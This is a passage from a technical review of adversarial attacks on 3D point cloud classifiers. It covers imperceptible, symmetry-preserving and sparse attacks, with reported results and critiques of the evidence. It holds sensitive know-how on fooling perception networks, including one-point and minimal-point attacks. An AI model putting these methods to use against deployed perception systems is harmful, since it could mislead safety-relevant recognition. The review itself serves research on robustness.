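| PGD | 7.16 | 6.26 | 4.30 | 5.03 | 3.72 | 4.40 |
| IFGM | 4.04 | 2.94 | 3.37 | 5.57 | 4.04 | 4.37 |
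| SI-Adv | 2.77 | 2.17 | 2.54 | 2.60 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

For PGD and IFGM, the flux correction reduces the HD more than the correction designed for the surface does, even though the latter should reduce it most. The distances therefore give little support to either paper's explanation of why its correction works.

Most of the reduction in HD in the complete attacks seems to come from controlling how far each point moves, rather than from either correction. In the table, IFGM with the flux correction has an HD of 0.0404, while FLAT, which adds the procedure for setting lengths, has 0.0037. The point-to-surface attack uses the same procedure and reaches 0.0052 even without its field. In FLAT, starting from a tangent or normal direction instead of the gradient made little difference to the distortion.

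### Stretching a parameter surface

*Deep Manifold Attack on Point Clouds via Parameter Plane Stretching* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the object as a flexible sheet. It uses FoldingNet, a network that learns to fold a flat grid into the shape of an object. An encoder summarises the cloud in 1,024 numbers, and a decoder uses these to map each of the 45 × 45 grid points to a position in space. The grid is the parameter plane, and the folded sheet is the manifold, a surface that looks flat at close range.

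The attack shifts only 16 control points on the plane. A thin-plate spline, a formula based on how a thin metal sheet bends, spreads these shifts smoothly over the whole grid. The decoder then folds the stretched grid into the adversarial cloud. A separate network learns from the training set which shifts to make, so the attack does not need a new search for each object. The attack loss stops falling only when the probability of the true class is below $1/k$ for $k$ classes (2.5% for 40 classes), which guarantees that some other class has a higher probability.

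Stretching the grid cannot by itself deform the surface, although the paper describes this as a deformation. As long as the grid stays inside the original square, its points slide along the same folded sheet. The shape can change in two other ways. First, the control points may move by up to 1 on a square with sides of 0.6, so the grid can leave the square and force the decoder to extrapolate. Second, Tang and colleagues hold the encoder and the classifier fixed while they train the attack, but apparently not the decoder, which could then learn to fold the grid differently.

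The attack succeeded on 91.1% to 97.5% of objects across three networks and two datasets, while attacks that optimise each object separately often reached 100%. On ShapeNet Part, the HD for PointNet was 0.033. If that value follows the squared formula in the paper's training loss, the unsquared distance is about 0.18, which would be a large change for an object in a unit sphere. The paper's pictures show uneven stretching and dramatic deformations when the spline is removed.

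In *Manifold Constraints for Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds*, Tang and colleagues use a parameter surface to limit damage to the object's surface. An invertible network maps each object to this parameter surface, a simple shape such as a sphere, so that every point has exactly one counterpart there. The attack still moves points in ordinary space, but it is penalized for changing local properties of the simple shape.

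A single sphere or sheet does not suit every object. A mug's handle forms a hole that a sphere lacks, so a mapping between them has to tear or distort the surface somewhere. The penalty could then treat neighbouring points on the handle as far apart.

### Coordinates in small cells

Tang, Du and colleagues, in *Imperceptible 3D Point Cloud Attacks on Lattice-based Barycentric Coordinates* (2025), avoid this problem by dividing the space around the object into tetrahedra. They split the cells in the top third for combined curvature and density into smaller ones, then adjust the cells' corners so that the points lie more evenly inside them.

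Each point's barycentric coordinates are four weights that sum to 1 and express its position as a weighted average of the cell's corners. In a cell with one corner at the origin and the others 0.1 along each axis, the point (0.02, 0.03, 0.01) has weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1). If the point moves by 0.01 along the first axis, its weights become (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), a change of length 0.14. The penalty is the average length of this change over the points in each cell, summed over the cells.

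Inside a fixed cell, the change in the weights is a linear function of the displacement, so this measure is an ordinary displacement penalty that depends on the cell's size and shape. The penalty for two points in one cell is the same whether they move in parallel or in opposite directions. It can keep both movements short, but it does not measure whether the points bunch together. It also has no separate term for leaving the surface.

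An experiment with cubes instead of tetrahedra supports this reading. A point's coordinates in a cube change by its displacement divided by the cube's side length, so the cube constraint uses no information about the surface. Adding it to IFGM lowered the CD on PointNet from 0.000404 to 0.000110. Tetrahedra lowered it further to 0.000087, and splitting and adjusting the cells lowered it to 0.000070. Nearly nine tenths of the total fall thus came from penalizing displacement, which IFGM does not do on its own. The tetrahedra mattered more in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which already limits distortion. Cubes lowered its CD from 0.000153 to 0.000137, and tetrahedra lowered it to 0.000101.

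The papers on FLAT, the point-to-surface field and the lattice report the same baseline results, so their attacks on PointNet with ModelNet40 are also comparable. All of these attacks succeeded on every object.

| Attack | CD (10⁻⁴) | HD (10⁻²) | $l_2$ norm | Curvature (10⁻²) | EMD (10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGM | 4.04 | 5.57 | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| ITA | 2.75 | 0.41 | 0.534 | 0.555 | 1.214 |
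| FLAT | 1.54 | 0.37 | 0.426 | 0.249 | 0.460 |
| Point-to-surface field | 1.11 | 0.36 | 0.366 | 0.260 | 0.449 |
| IFGM with sphere constraint | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.264 | 0.478 | 0.472 |
| IFGM with lattice constraint | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.283 |

The lattice gives the lowest value on every measure except the HD, where the sphere is clearly better, possibly because the lattice penalty sums lengths rather than squared lengths and so allows a few longer displacements if the rest stay short. The sphere constraint does worse on curvature than FLAT and the point-to-surface field, which is surprising for a method meant to preserve the surface. But small displacements alone can produce low values throughout this table, so the table does not show which method best preserves the surface for a given amount of movement.

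### Hiding changes in complex regions

*Hide in Thicket* rejects the aim of preserving the exact shape, arguing that people know how a smooth area should look but have no precise expectation for a complex one. Its attack, HiT-ADV, therefore deforms the object smoothly around points in complex regions.

The attack chooses where to disturb the surface by giving each point a score with two parts. The first is saliency, the point's contribution to the correct classification, a measure taken from research on deleting points. The second is the standard deviation of the curvature among the point's neighbours. This part favours places where the curvature varies, so a regular sphere would score low on it even though it bends everywhere. The attack then divides the object into regions, picks the highest-scoring point in each, and keeps the highest-scoring of these as centres.

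Each centre $c_i$ has a displacement $\delta_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$. A point $p$ moves by a weighted average of the centres' displacements:

$$p' = p + \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p-c_i\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

Neighbouring points have almost the same weights, so they move by almost the same amount. Suppose two centres, A and B, lie 0.2 apart and both have a width of 0.1. If A has an upward displacement of 0.05 and B has none, the point at A rises by 0.044, a point halfway between them by 0.025, and the point at B by 0.006.

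Dividing by the total weight also has a drawback. A point 0.3 beyond A, on the side away from B, has a tiny weight for A but a far smaller one for B, so it rises by the full 0.05, which is more than the point at the centre of the deformation moves. With a single centre, the entire object would shift. The formula therefore moves flat parts as well as complex regions, though a flat part that moves as a whole stays flat.

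Three penalties shape the deformation. One favours small displacements and wide kernels, and another is the Chamfer distance. The third, the hiding term, favours narrow kernels at complex centres and wide ones at smoother centres, which puts abrupt changes where the surface is already irregular. HiT-ADV succeeded on every object in tests on PointNet and DGCNN. The following results, where lower values are better, are for PointNet on ModelNet40, and the other attacks succeeded there on at least 99.3% of objects.

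| Attack | Change in curvature variation | Unevenness | Distance to neighbours (10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.950 | 0.297 | 0.736 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 2.313 | 0.370 | 0.608 |
| GeoA³ | 1.711 | 0.292 | 0.717 |
| SI-Adv | 1.460 | 0.306 | 1.598 |
| HiT-ADV | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.745 |

HiT-ADV has a large advantage only in the first column, which uses the same quantity as the attack's search for centres. The paper itself calls this measure fully related to its method. On the two independent measures, HiT-ADV is barely ahead on one and behind three other attacks on the other. Removing the hiding term raised the first measure from 0.471 to 0.883 but raised unevenness only from 0.288 to 0.295. The curvature measure also counts a given change equally on a flat panel and in a complex region, so even a very low value would not be evidence that complexity hides changes.

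EIA, the edge-aware attack of Wang and colleagues, finds edges by detecting abrupt changes in geometry and in semantic features, which describe what a part of the object is. It concentrates the perturbation on the edge points and suppresses it elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues perturb smooth regions as well as sharp ones. Their attack links each point to its ten nearest neighbours and computes a wavelet around it, a signal that is strong near the point and fades across the links. The points where the signal exceeds a small threshold form a patch. The attack ranks a selection of these patches by curvature and perturbs about half the points. The sharp variant moves points along their normals in the patches with the highest curvature. The smooth variant moves points in the tangent plane in the patches with the lowest curvature. Each point in the smooth variant can move only along the direction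 given by the sum of the two tangent eigenvectors, which is arbitrary on a flat panel.

Both variants succeeded on every object in ModelNet40:

| Network | CD (10⁻⁴), sharp | CD (10⁻⁴), smooth | HD (10⁻²), sharp | HD (10⁻²), smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DGCNN | 8 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| PointConv | 12 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| CurveNet | 7 | 6 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The smooth variant does at least as well throughout, and also on ShapeNet Part. The variants differ in direction as well as location, and tangent moves on a smooth patch tend to score well on these distances anyway, so this result may not contradict the case for complex regions.

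On PointNet, random patches with unrestricted directions gave an HD of 0.0044, compared with 0.0020 for both the sharp-patch and smooth-patch variants. Restricting the perturbation clearly helped there, but the choice between sharp and smooth patches made almost no difference.

### Conflicting assumptions about vision

FLAT assumes that people easily notice uneven spacing, while the point-to-surface attack assumes that they tolerate points sliding farther along the surface. Each assumption can hold, depending on how the points move. If a whole patch slides together, its spacing changes only around the rim, but if the points slide independently, clumps and gaps appear everywhere.

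The lattice method and HiT-ADV treat complex regions differently. The lattice method splits cells where curvature and density are high, and halving the size of a cell doubles the change in barycentric coordinates for the same displacement. The lattice method therefore tends to discourage movement most in the regions that HiT-ADV preferentially perturbs.

Changes at edges may also be easy to notice if, as *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* holds, people rely mainly on depth and outline to see the shape of a bare point cloud. The edge of a tabletop is part of its outline from most viewpoints, so a ragged edge could be easier to see than slight roughness in the middle.

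The evidence for these assumptions is mostly geometric. The papers on FLAT, the point-to-surface attack, the lattice method and the wavelet attack compare them with other attacks using computed measures and pictures, without human participants. *Hide in Thicket* calls its premise an intuition and supports it in the same way. Tang, Wu and colleagues suggest that people would explain a deformed table by a cloth lying on it, or a flattened cap by pressure from above, but they did not test this with participants.

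The traffic cone study in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* comes closest to testing that last idea, but its result may not extend to a point cloud or to an aeroplane with a bent wing.

A design from image research could be adapted to test directly where people notice a deformation less on a point cloud. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* questions the common claim that attacks are imperceptible. Its 2019 study had 35 participants and used 80 photographs from 20 classes, each in its original form and in two versions altered by different attacks. For point clouds, the two altered versions could contain the same deformation, once on a flat part and once in a complex region, and participants could give ratings like those in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*.

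## Keeping the object's symmetry

FLAT, the lattice method and HiT-ADV control spacing, displacement or deformation, but none compares the left side of an object with the right. Suppose an attack shifts the lower ends of a chair's two front legs by 0.02. The chair stays symmetric if both legs lean outwards, but looks crooked if both lean to the right. The $l_2$ norm is the same in both cases, and the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances hardly differ. An attack meant to keep a chair or an aeroplane looking regular therefore needs a separate rule for symmetry.

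### Mirror planes in a sampled cloud

A mirror plane consists of all positions $x$ with $m\cdot x = b$, where $m$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the plane. Reflection in the plane takes

$$x \;\mapsto\; Mx + 2bm, \qquad M = I - 2mm^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $M$ reverses the part of a vector along $m$ and keeps the rest. For the plane between left and right, $m$ = (1, 0, 0) and $b$ = 0, so $M = \mathrm{diag}(-1, 1, 1)$ and the point (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) goes to (−0.3, 0.2, 0.5). A displacement has a direction and a length but no position, so $M$ alone reflects it. The mean of an exactly symmetric cloud lies on its mirror plane, which means that subtracting the mean from every point makes $b$ zero. The formulas below assume this.

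A cloud is exactly symmetric if every point $p_i$ has a partner $p_j = Mp_i$ in the cloud. Points on the plane are their own partners. A sampled cloud is almost never symmetric in this sense, even if the object is, because random sampling does not choose matching positions on the two armrests of a chair. Approximate symmetry needs a tolerance $\tau$. One way to measure it is the share of points whose reflection has some point of the cloud within that distance:

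$$s_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\big\{\,i : \min_j \|Mp_i - p_j\| \le \tau\,\big\}.$$

The tolerance cannot be very small. If 1,024 points are spread at random over a surface of area 4, about a third of the area of the unit sphere around the object, the average distance from a place on the surface to the nearest point is about $\tfrac12\sqrt{4/1024}$, or 0.031. Even a perfectly symmetric chair therefore has mirror errors of about 0.03, more than three times the average displacement in the attack of Xiang and colleagues. At this density, comparing each reflected point with the nearest sampled point cannot detect small asymmetries. Measuring the distance from each reflected point to the surface works better, because most of the 0.031 is distance along the surface.

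Software also has to find the symmetry plane. The computational model in *Monocular reconstruction of shapes of natural objects from orthographic and perspective images*, a study of human shape perception, picks two points at random, takes the plane that bisects the line between them and counts the points that are symmetric about it within a tolerance. It repeats this many times and keeps the plane with the highest count. For example, the points (0.31, 0.2, 0.1) and (−0.29, 0.2, 0.1) give the plane $x$ = 0.01. In an exactly symmetric cloud of 1,024 points, a random pair has about a 1 in 1,023 chance of being mirror images, so the program needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of picking at least one such pair.

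The lecture slides *Symmetry Detection and Symmetrization* describe a version in which each pair of points votes for a plane and the software looks for clusters of votes. It first discards pairs whose surface curvatures don't match, which avoids many useless votes. The spread of a cluster shows how approximate the symmetry is, and its height shows how large a patch the symmetry covers, so the method can also find symmetries that hold for only part of an object.

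### Symmetric objects and symmetric functions

In research on point cloud networks, a "symmetric function" is one that gives the same output whatever the order of the points, as PointNet's max pooling does. DeepSym is named after this property, not after mirror symmetry. Sun and colleagues used DeepSym to raise PointNet's accuracy under attack to 47.0% after adversarial training.

A reflection-invariant network gives any cloud and its mirror image the same output, whether or not the object is symmetric. Invariance to point order does not guarantee this. For example, a PointNet could have a single feature, equal to the $x$-coordinate. Two points at $x$ = 0.3 and $x$ = −0.1 then give a maximum of 0.3 in either order, but their reflections lie at −0.3 and 0.1 and give a maximum of 0.1.

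If the two points instead lie at 0.3 and −0.3, the cloud and its reflection are the same set, so any network that ignores order must give them the same output. But the gradient is still asymmetric, because only the point on the right affects the maximum. A symmetric object and an order-independent network therefore do not guarantee a symmetric attack.

Some networks are invariant to reflection by design. *E3Sym* (2023), a method for finding mirror planes, describes the neighbourhood of each point with features that do not change when the shape is rotated, moved or reflected. For a known plane, averaging an ordinary classifier's outputs for the cloud and its reflection makes the result invariant to reflection in that plane. A classifier may also learn approximate invariance if its training data include mirrored copies.

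### How readily people see a broken symmetry

People are very good at detecting mirror symmetry in flat patterns. *The Role of Visual Eccentricity on Preference for Abstract Symmetry* cites experiments in which people accurately distinguished symmetric clouds of dots from random ones after a brief look, even with noise mixed in. According to *The Effect of Blindness on Spatial Asymmetries*, people can detect symmetry in a few tens of milliseconds, especially when the axis is vertical. The advantage of the vertical axis may come from visual experience, since people blind from an early age seem to lack it.

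These results make it plausible that a lopsided attack would stand out, but the experiments break symmetry much more drastically than an attack does. *Emergence of symmetry selectivity in the visual areas of the human brain* used patterns with 100%, 75%, 50% and 0% symmetry, made by moving a share of the dots to random places. *The role of motion and number of element locations in mirror symmetry* used patterns of 40 dots that mixed symmetric dots with noise. An attack typically leaves every point close to its partner's reflection. We can therefore infer little from the proportion of scattered dots that people detect about whether they would notice a shift of 0.01, particularly in a cloud whose points already miss their mirror positions by 0.03. A whole leg that leans by 0.05 may be easier to notice, because its points all shift the same way.

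The evidence is more mixed for solid objects. *Monocular reconstruction of shapes of natural objects from orthographic and perspective images* treats symmetry as the main constraint people use to recover a 3D shape from a picture. *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception* reports an experiment in which three people judged whether two shapes were the same. They judged symmetric polyhedra reliably with either one eye or two, as the paper's theory predicts.

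In *Bilateral Symmetry Has No Effect on Stereoscopic Shape Judgments* (2021), Yu, Petrov and Todd compared symmetric polyhedra with versions whose corners they had displaced at random. The mirror planes were at 45 degrees to the line of sight, an angle at which an object's shape can be computed mathematically from its symmetry. As the viewing distance changed, participants misjudged the depth of both kinds of object in the same way, and symmetry had no detectable effect. This is evidence that people don't use symmetry to judge depth with two eyes. Participants were not asked to look for asymmetry, however, so people might still notice the displaced corners.

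People can also miss an object's symmetry. Sugihara and Pinna, in *Rectangularity Is Stronger Than Symmetry in Interpreting 2D Pictures as 3D Objects*, showed participants pictures of a symmetric object made of two blocks. Many participants saw one or two rectangular blocks and judged the whole to be asymmetric. A commentary on the paper, *Rectangularity is stronger than symmetry in interpreting 2D pictures*, argues that the pictures allow other symmetric interpretations that the study did not consider, and that the shading in one picture was possible for the intended shape only if its faces reflected light unequally.

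The viewpoint matters too. *Current status of mathematical foundations of the Gestalt concepts in psychophysics* describes a classic experiment by Hochberg and McAlister with four line drawings of the same transparent cube. The more symmetrical the drawing was, the less likely people were to see a cube. A crooked chair leg should be easy to spot from straight ahead, where the rest of the picture is symmetric. When the chair is shown from an angle, the picture is asymmetric, and the viewer has to work out the chair's shape before comparing its two sides. Papers on attacks usually show objects from an angle, so their pictures may hide this kind of damage.

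### SymAttack

Tang, Wang and colleagues presented *SymAttack*, an attack that takes symmetry into account to be imperceptible, at ACM Multimedia 2024. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* describes it as using objects' intrinsic symmetry and credits both it and HiT-ADV with significantly improving visual naturalness. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists symmetry and uniformity among the structural assumptions that attacks have used to keep perturbations perceptually coherent.

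Later comparisons provide little evidence about how well this works. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* compares its own methods with eight others, including HiT-ADV but not SymAttack. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* has the same lead author as SymAttack and cites it, but does not use it as a baseline. None of that paper's six measures of imperceptibility assesses symmetry.

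### A simple correction

The following rule, which is not SymAttack's, illustrates how an attack can preserve symmetry. Designers in computer graphics face a related problem when they want to edit a model without losing its regularity. *Real-Time Symmetry-Preserving Deformation* belongs to a line of work that first analyses a shape's structure and then uses the result to guide the editing. For an attack on an exactly symmetric cloud, the analysis consists of the symmetry plane and a list of which points mirror each other.

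Suppose the attack has chosen displacements $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ for two partners. The correction reflects $\delta_j$ to the other side, averages it with $\delta_i$, and gives the partner the mirror image of the result:

$$\delta_i' = \tfrac12\,(\delta_i + M\delta_j), \qquad \delta_j' = M\delta_i'.$$

With $M = \mathrm{diag}(-1, 1, 1)$, let $\delta_i$ = (0.02, 0.01, 0) and $\delta_j$ = (0.01, 0, 0). The reflection of $\delta_j$ is (−0.01, 0, 0). Averaging it with $\delta_i$ gives the corrected displacement (0.005, 0.005, 0) for point $i$, and reflecting that gives (−0.005, 0.005, 0) for point $j$. The correction reduces the combined $l_2$ norm of the two displacements from 0.0245 to 0.01.

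The correction mostly removed a shift of both points to the right by 0.015. If every point in the cloud shifted this way, the object would still be perfectly symmetric, but about a plane 0.015 further to the right. The rule removes the shift anyway because it keeps the old plane. A more careful version would refit the plane after each step, or subtract any movement of the whole object before averaging.

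### What symmetry costs the attacker

To first order, averaging does not weaken the attack if the cloud is exactly symmetric and reflection does not change the network's output. In other cases it could, because it changes the directions given by the gradient.

Let $L(P)$ be the attack loss and $g_i(P)$ its gradient with respect to the $i$-th point. Indifference to reflection means that $L(MP) = L(P)$ for every cloud. Differentiating both sides with respect to $p_i$ gives

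$$M\,g_i(MP) = g_i(P), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad g_i(MP) = M\,g_i(P).$$

If the cloud is exactly symmetric, $MP$ contains the same points as $P$ in another order, and its $i$-th point is the partner $p_j$. As the network ignores order, $g_i(MP)$ must equal $g_j(P)$. It follows that

$$g_j = M g_i.$$

The gradient is already symmetric, so a step along it, whether whole-cloud or per-point, moves mirror partners by equal amounts in mirrored directions. The correction therefore leaves the step unchanged.

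The result also covers perturbations that were initially asymmetric. To first order, two partners change the loss by $g_i\cdot\delta_i + g_j\cdot\delta_j$. If $g_j = Mg_i$, the corrected displacements give the same sum. Suppose the gradients in the example are (0.3, −0.4, 0) and (−0.3, −0.4, 0). The original displacements change the loss by 0.002 − 0.003 = −0.001. The corrected ones contribute −0.0005 each, so the total is again −0.001, although the corrected perturbation is less than half as long as the original.

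With longer steps, the correction can still change the attack's strength. The asymmetric part it removes has no first-order effect on the loss, but it can have a second-order one. Removing it weakens the attack if the loss curves downwards in that direction and strengthens the attack if the loss curves upwards.

The gradient of max pooling may not exist on a symmetric cloud. Take a feature equal to the absolute value of $x$, which reflection doesn't change, and two points at 0.3 and −0.3. Both points give the maximum value, 0.3. Software that assigns the gradient to only one of them might move the right-hand point inwards by 0.02, but the other point keeps the maximum at 0.3. The correction moves both inwards by 0.01, which lowers the maximum to 0.29. If the attacker wants to raise the maximum, moving one point outwards by 0.02 gives 0.32, while the corrected step gives 0.31. Averaging the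 outputs of an ordinary PointNet for the cloud and its reflection usually avoids such ties.

An ordinary network responds differently to left and right, so its gradient also has an asymmetric part, which the correction removes. How much this weakens the attack depends on how the gradients at mirrored points compare. The following values are for a step that moves the whole cloud.

| Gradients at the two partners | Length left after correction | First-order effect left |
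|---|---|---|
| Mirror images of each other | 100% | 100% |
| Zero at one partner | 71% | 50% |
| Mirror images with opposite signs | 0% | 0% |

The middle row matters most for PointNet, where a critical point can easily have a partner that supplies no maximum. The correction then applies half the movement to a point with no immediate influence. If the attacker lengthens the corrected step to its original length, the effect rises from 50% to 71% of the original. Keeping the symmetry also moves more points, which is a drawback for an attack meant to change only a few.

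Uneven sampling causes a further loss, because points in real clouds lack exact mirror partners. The point nearest to $Mp_i$ can serve as a substitute, but this relation need not be mutual. Suppose two points on the right armrest are both matched to the same point on the left. If one moves outwards by 0.02 and the other inwards by 0.02, the left point can mirror only one of them. Averaging over several neighbours would leave it almost still. Such averaging keeps broad movements, such as the leaning of a leg, and suppresses fine ones, so the symmetry rule also smooths the perturbation. An experiment would have to separate these two effects to show that symmetry itself makes the attack less perceptible.

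### A chair, a plant and half a car

The correction works well on a chair. If the attack bends the left front leg outwards by 0.05 and leaves the right one alone, the correction bends both outwards by 0.025, and a viewer could take the result for a chair with splayed legs. But one plane through the middle preserves only left-right symmetry. A round leg is also symmetric about planes through its own axis, and the correction allows a bulge on one side of it as long as the other leg has the mirrored bulge. Preserving the symmetry within each leg requires separate planes for the parts. A chair with a writing tablet on one arm is less symmetric than the correction requires, since the tablet has no counterpart, so the tablet's points should stay unpaired.

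A plant with irregular foliage has no symmetry to keep, but this is hard to recognise because a loose tolerance can make almost any cloud look symmetric. The table gives the expected share of points whose reflection lies near a point of the cloud. It compares 1,024 random points on a perfectly symmetric surface of area 4 with 1,024 points scattered at random through the unit sphere, a crude model of foliage.

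| Tolerance $\tau$ | Symmetric surface | Random foliage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 52% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 12% |
| 0.10 | over 99% | 64% |

The calculation ignores the object's edges and tests only one plane. A program that searches thousands of planes and keeps the best would find somewhat higher values for foliage. A tolerance of about 0.05 still separates the two cases well, but 0.10 would pair up most of the plant's points. Although the correction could still be useful for the pot, it would then average the displacements of unrelated leaves and weaken the attack. This wouldn't make the attack less visible, because people don't expect one side of a plant to mirror the other.

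A half-scanned car gives an asymmetric point cloud even though the car itself is symmetric. *E3Sym* notes that finding a mirror plane is harder when part of a symmetric shape is missing. Even with the correct plane, a point on the visible door has its reflection on the far side, where the scanner recorded nothing. The recorded point nearest that reflection may lie on the roof, and pairing it with the door point would mix displacements from surfaces that face different ways. A tolerance prevents this by leaving the door unpaired, but the correction then affects only areas scanned on both sides of the plane, such as parts of the roof and bonnet.

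The software may also detect the wrong symmetry plane. The front and rear wheels on the visible side resemble each other, so a plane across the middle of the car could produce more matches than the true one along its length. The correction would then pair the bonnet with the boot. Completing the missing side first would give the visible points their partners back, but the attacker would also compute displacements for points that are not in the scan and would have to discard them. A person looking at the half-scan cannot compare the two sides of the car, so symmetry between them does little to hide the attack.

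## Moving few points, and points that work together

Sparse attacks change as few points as possible, even if each has to move farther. The usual measure of sparsity is the $l_0$ norm of the perturbation, which is the number of points with a nonzero displacement.

The difficulty is choosing which points to move. A cloud of 1,024 points has more than $10^{63}$ subsets of 34 points, so no attack can test them all. The simplest method is to score each point separately. But two points can have a joint effect that their separate scores do not predict, and the most recent of these attacks is designed to exploit this.

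### Deleting the points that matter

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, score each point by how much the classification would suffer without it. Deletion is all or nothing and has no gradient, so they replace it with a small shift towards the centre of the object, where a point carries little information about the shape. If $r_i$ is the distance of point $p_i$ from the centre and $L$ the attack loss, their usual score is

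$$s_i = r_i^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}.$$

A high score means that the attack loss falls when the point moves inwards. The factor $r_i^2$ gives more weight to points far from the centre. A point at distance 1 with a slope of 0.1 scores 0.1, while a point at distance 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.05. The method moves points to the centre as a substitute for deleting them. In a test of this substitution, the network gave the same class to a cloud with 100 points deleted and to the cloud with those points moved to the centre in more than 95% of cases.

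Scores computed once don't account for how points depend on one another, so the attack deletes five points at a time and recomputes the scores after each batch. Deleting 200 of 1,024 points this way lowered PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3%. Deleting random points instead left it at 87.7%, and deleting the critical points that supplied the most maxima left it at 58.1%. The attack lowered PointNet++'s accuracy to 58.5% and DGCNN's to 64.2%.

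These deletions are easy to see because the deleted points form clusters, such as the base of a lamp. Zheng and colleagues note that people also see some of the remaining clouds as other objects. In those cases the network's new prediction is arguably not a mistake.

In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) look for the smallest set of points whose removal changes the class. They search only among critical points, which they define as those whose removal changes the pooled feature. In one example, PointNet classified a man in a winter coat as a plant after 32 of the 2,048 points were removed. In the worst case, removing at most 6.5% of the occupied input reduced accuracy to zero.

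This definition of a critical point misses points that can substitute for each other. If two points both give a feature its maximum of 5, removing either one changes nothing, so neither counts as critical, even though removing both lowers the maximum.

### Choosing points and displacements together

Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, move points instead of deleting them. They give each point a switch $a_i$, which is 1 if the point moves and 0 if it stays, and a displacement $e_i$. The attack minimises

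$$\lambda_1 \sum_i a_i + \lambda_2\, D(P,P') + h(P'), \qquad p_i' = p_i + a_i e_i,$$

where $h$ is the margin by which the true class leads and becomes zero once the network is wrong. Finding the best switches exactly is generally intractable, so the attack lets each $a_i$ take any value between 0 and 1. It starts every switch at random at either 0.0001 or 0.9999, runs 250 gradient steps, and counts every point with a nonzero switch as selected.

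As printed, the relaxed problem does not by itself favour moving few points. If the optimiser halves $a_i$ and doubles $e_i$, the point ends up in the same place, but the penalty on the switches falls. The optimiser could therefore shrink the penalty almost to nothing while moving every point. The near-binary start and the limited number of steps probably prevent this in practice.

The attack fooled PointNet on 89.38% of ModelNet40 objects and moved 36 points on average. On ScanObjectNN it reached 91.72% with 34 points. An untargeted version of Xiang and colleagues' attack reached 85.9% on ModelNet40 but moved 967 points. DGCNN was harder to fool, with a success rate of 62.16% and 107 points moved.

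About half the points the attack selected in PointNet were critical points, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of one. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack finds the vulnerable points by itself. But a random choice would produce a similar overlap if about half of all points were critical. This is possible, since roughly 580 of 1,024 points had a nonzero gradient in the one-step attack of Liu and colleagues.

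The starting set also made little difference to the success rate on ScanObjectNN:

| Points selected at the start | Success | Points moved |
|---|---|---|
| Critical points | 88.04% | 29 |
| Random points | 90.16% | 37 |
| All points | 91.12% | 60 |

Many different small subsets therefore seem able to fool PointNet. Kim and colleagues add that starting from critical points makes the result more perceptible, because the Chamfer distance (CD) rises to 0.000953. That value is almost certainly a misprint, because the Hausdorff distance (HD) for the same attacks is 0.00828, and 29 points that each lie at most that far from the original cloud can add only about 0.00023 to the CD.

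They also compared their attack with the selection rules from the two deletion papers, moving the selected points instead of deleting them to make the comparison fair. These versions had success rates between 19% and 63%. In all but one, however, the HD was almost exactly 0.0025, compared with 0.0188 for the new attack. The older rules were apparently tested with moves about seven times shorter, so the comparison does not show which rule picks better points.

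Shi, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Shape Prior Guided Attack*, use the object's shape to narrow the search. Their attack, SPGA, considers positions close to the existing points and slides a small block through the box that encloses the object. It then adds up the $l_2$ norms of the perturbation inside each block:

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \sum_{\text{blocks } b} \|\Delta_b\|_2.$$

This penalty pushes the movement of whole blocks to zero. Suppose two points each move by 0.03. If they are in separate blocks, the penalty is 0.06, but if they are in the same block, it is only $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.03^2}$, or 0.042. The penalty therefore favours a few disturbed places, each with several moved points. A second penalty favours neighbours that move alike, so it is surprising that Shi and colleagues describe their perturbations as less clustered than earlier ones. Their method of placing the block may explain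 this.

SPGA changed between 3.67% and 4.73% of the points, depending on which of eight networks it attacked. On PointNet, it changed 4.36% of the points, or about 89 of 2,048. Shi and colleagues report that the attack of Xiang and colleagues changed 7.64% of the points, while Kim and colleagues report that it moved over 90%. Shi's and Kim's groups must have counted differently, so their sparsity figures are not comparable. Shi and colleagues did not compare their attack with that of Kim and colleagues because no code was available.

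### One point is enough if it can go anywhere

Tan and Kotthaus reduced the number of moved points to one. Their one-point attack, OPA, chooses that point using integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's decisions that averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. This average can capture influence that the gradient at the input misses, because the network's response may already have levelled off there. OPA then moves the point by gradient steps and adds random noise when progress stalls.

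On PointNet, OPA succeeded on 98.7% of objects by moving only one point. Choosing that point by its plain gradient lowered the success rate to 82.5%. The noise mattered more than the selection rule, because the attack succeeded on only 56.1% of objects without it.

The point has to move a long way. The average Hausdorff distance (HD), without squaring, was 0.845, nearly the radius of the object. Tan and Kotthaus call this acceptable because it comes to 0.488 per axis, or 24.4% of the range from −1 to 1. The HD was 1.69 against DGCNN and 16.1 against PointNet++. At 16.1, the point is about eight object diameters away, and rescaling the attacked cloud to fit the unit sphere would shrink the object to about a sixteenth of its size.

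Max pooling makes this possible because a single extreme point can supply many maxima at once. Replacing the last pooling layer of PointNet reduced the success rate:

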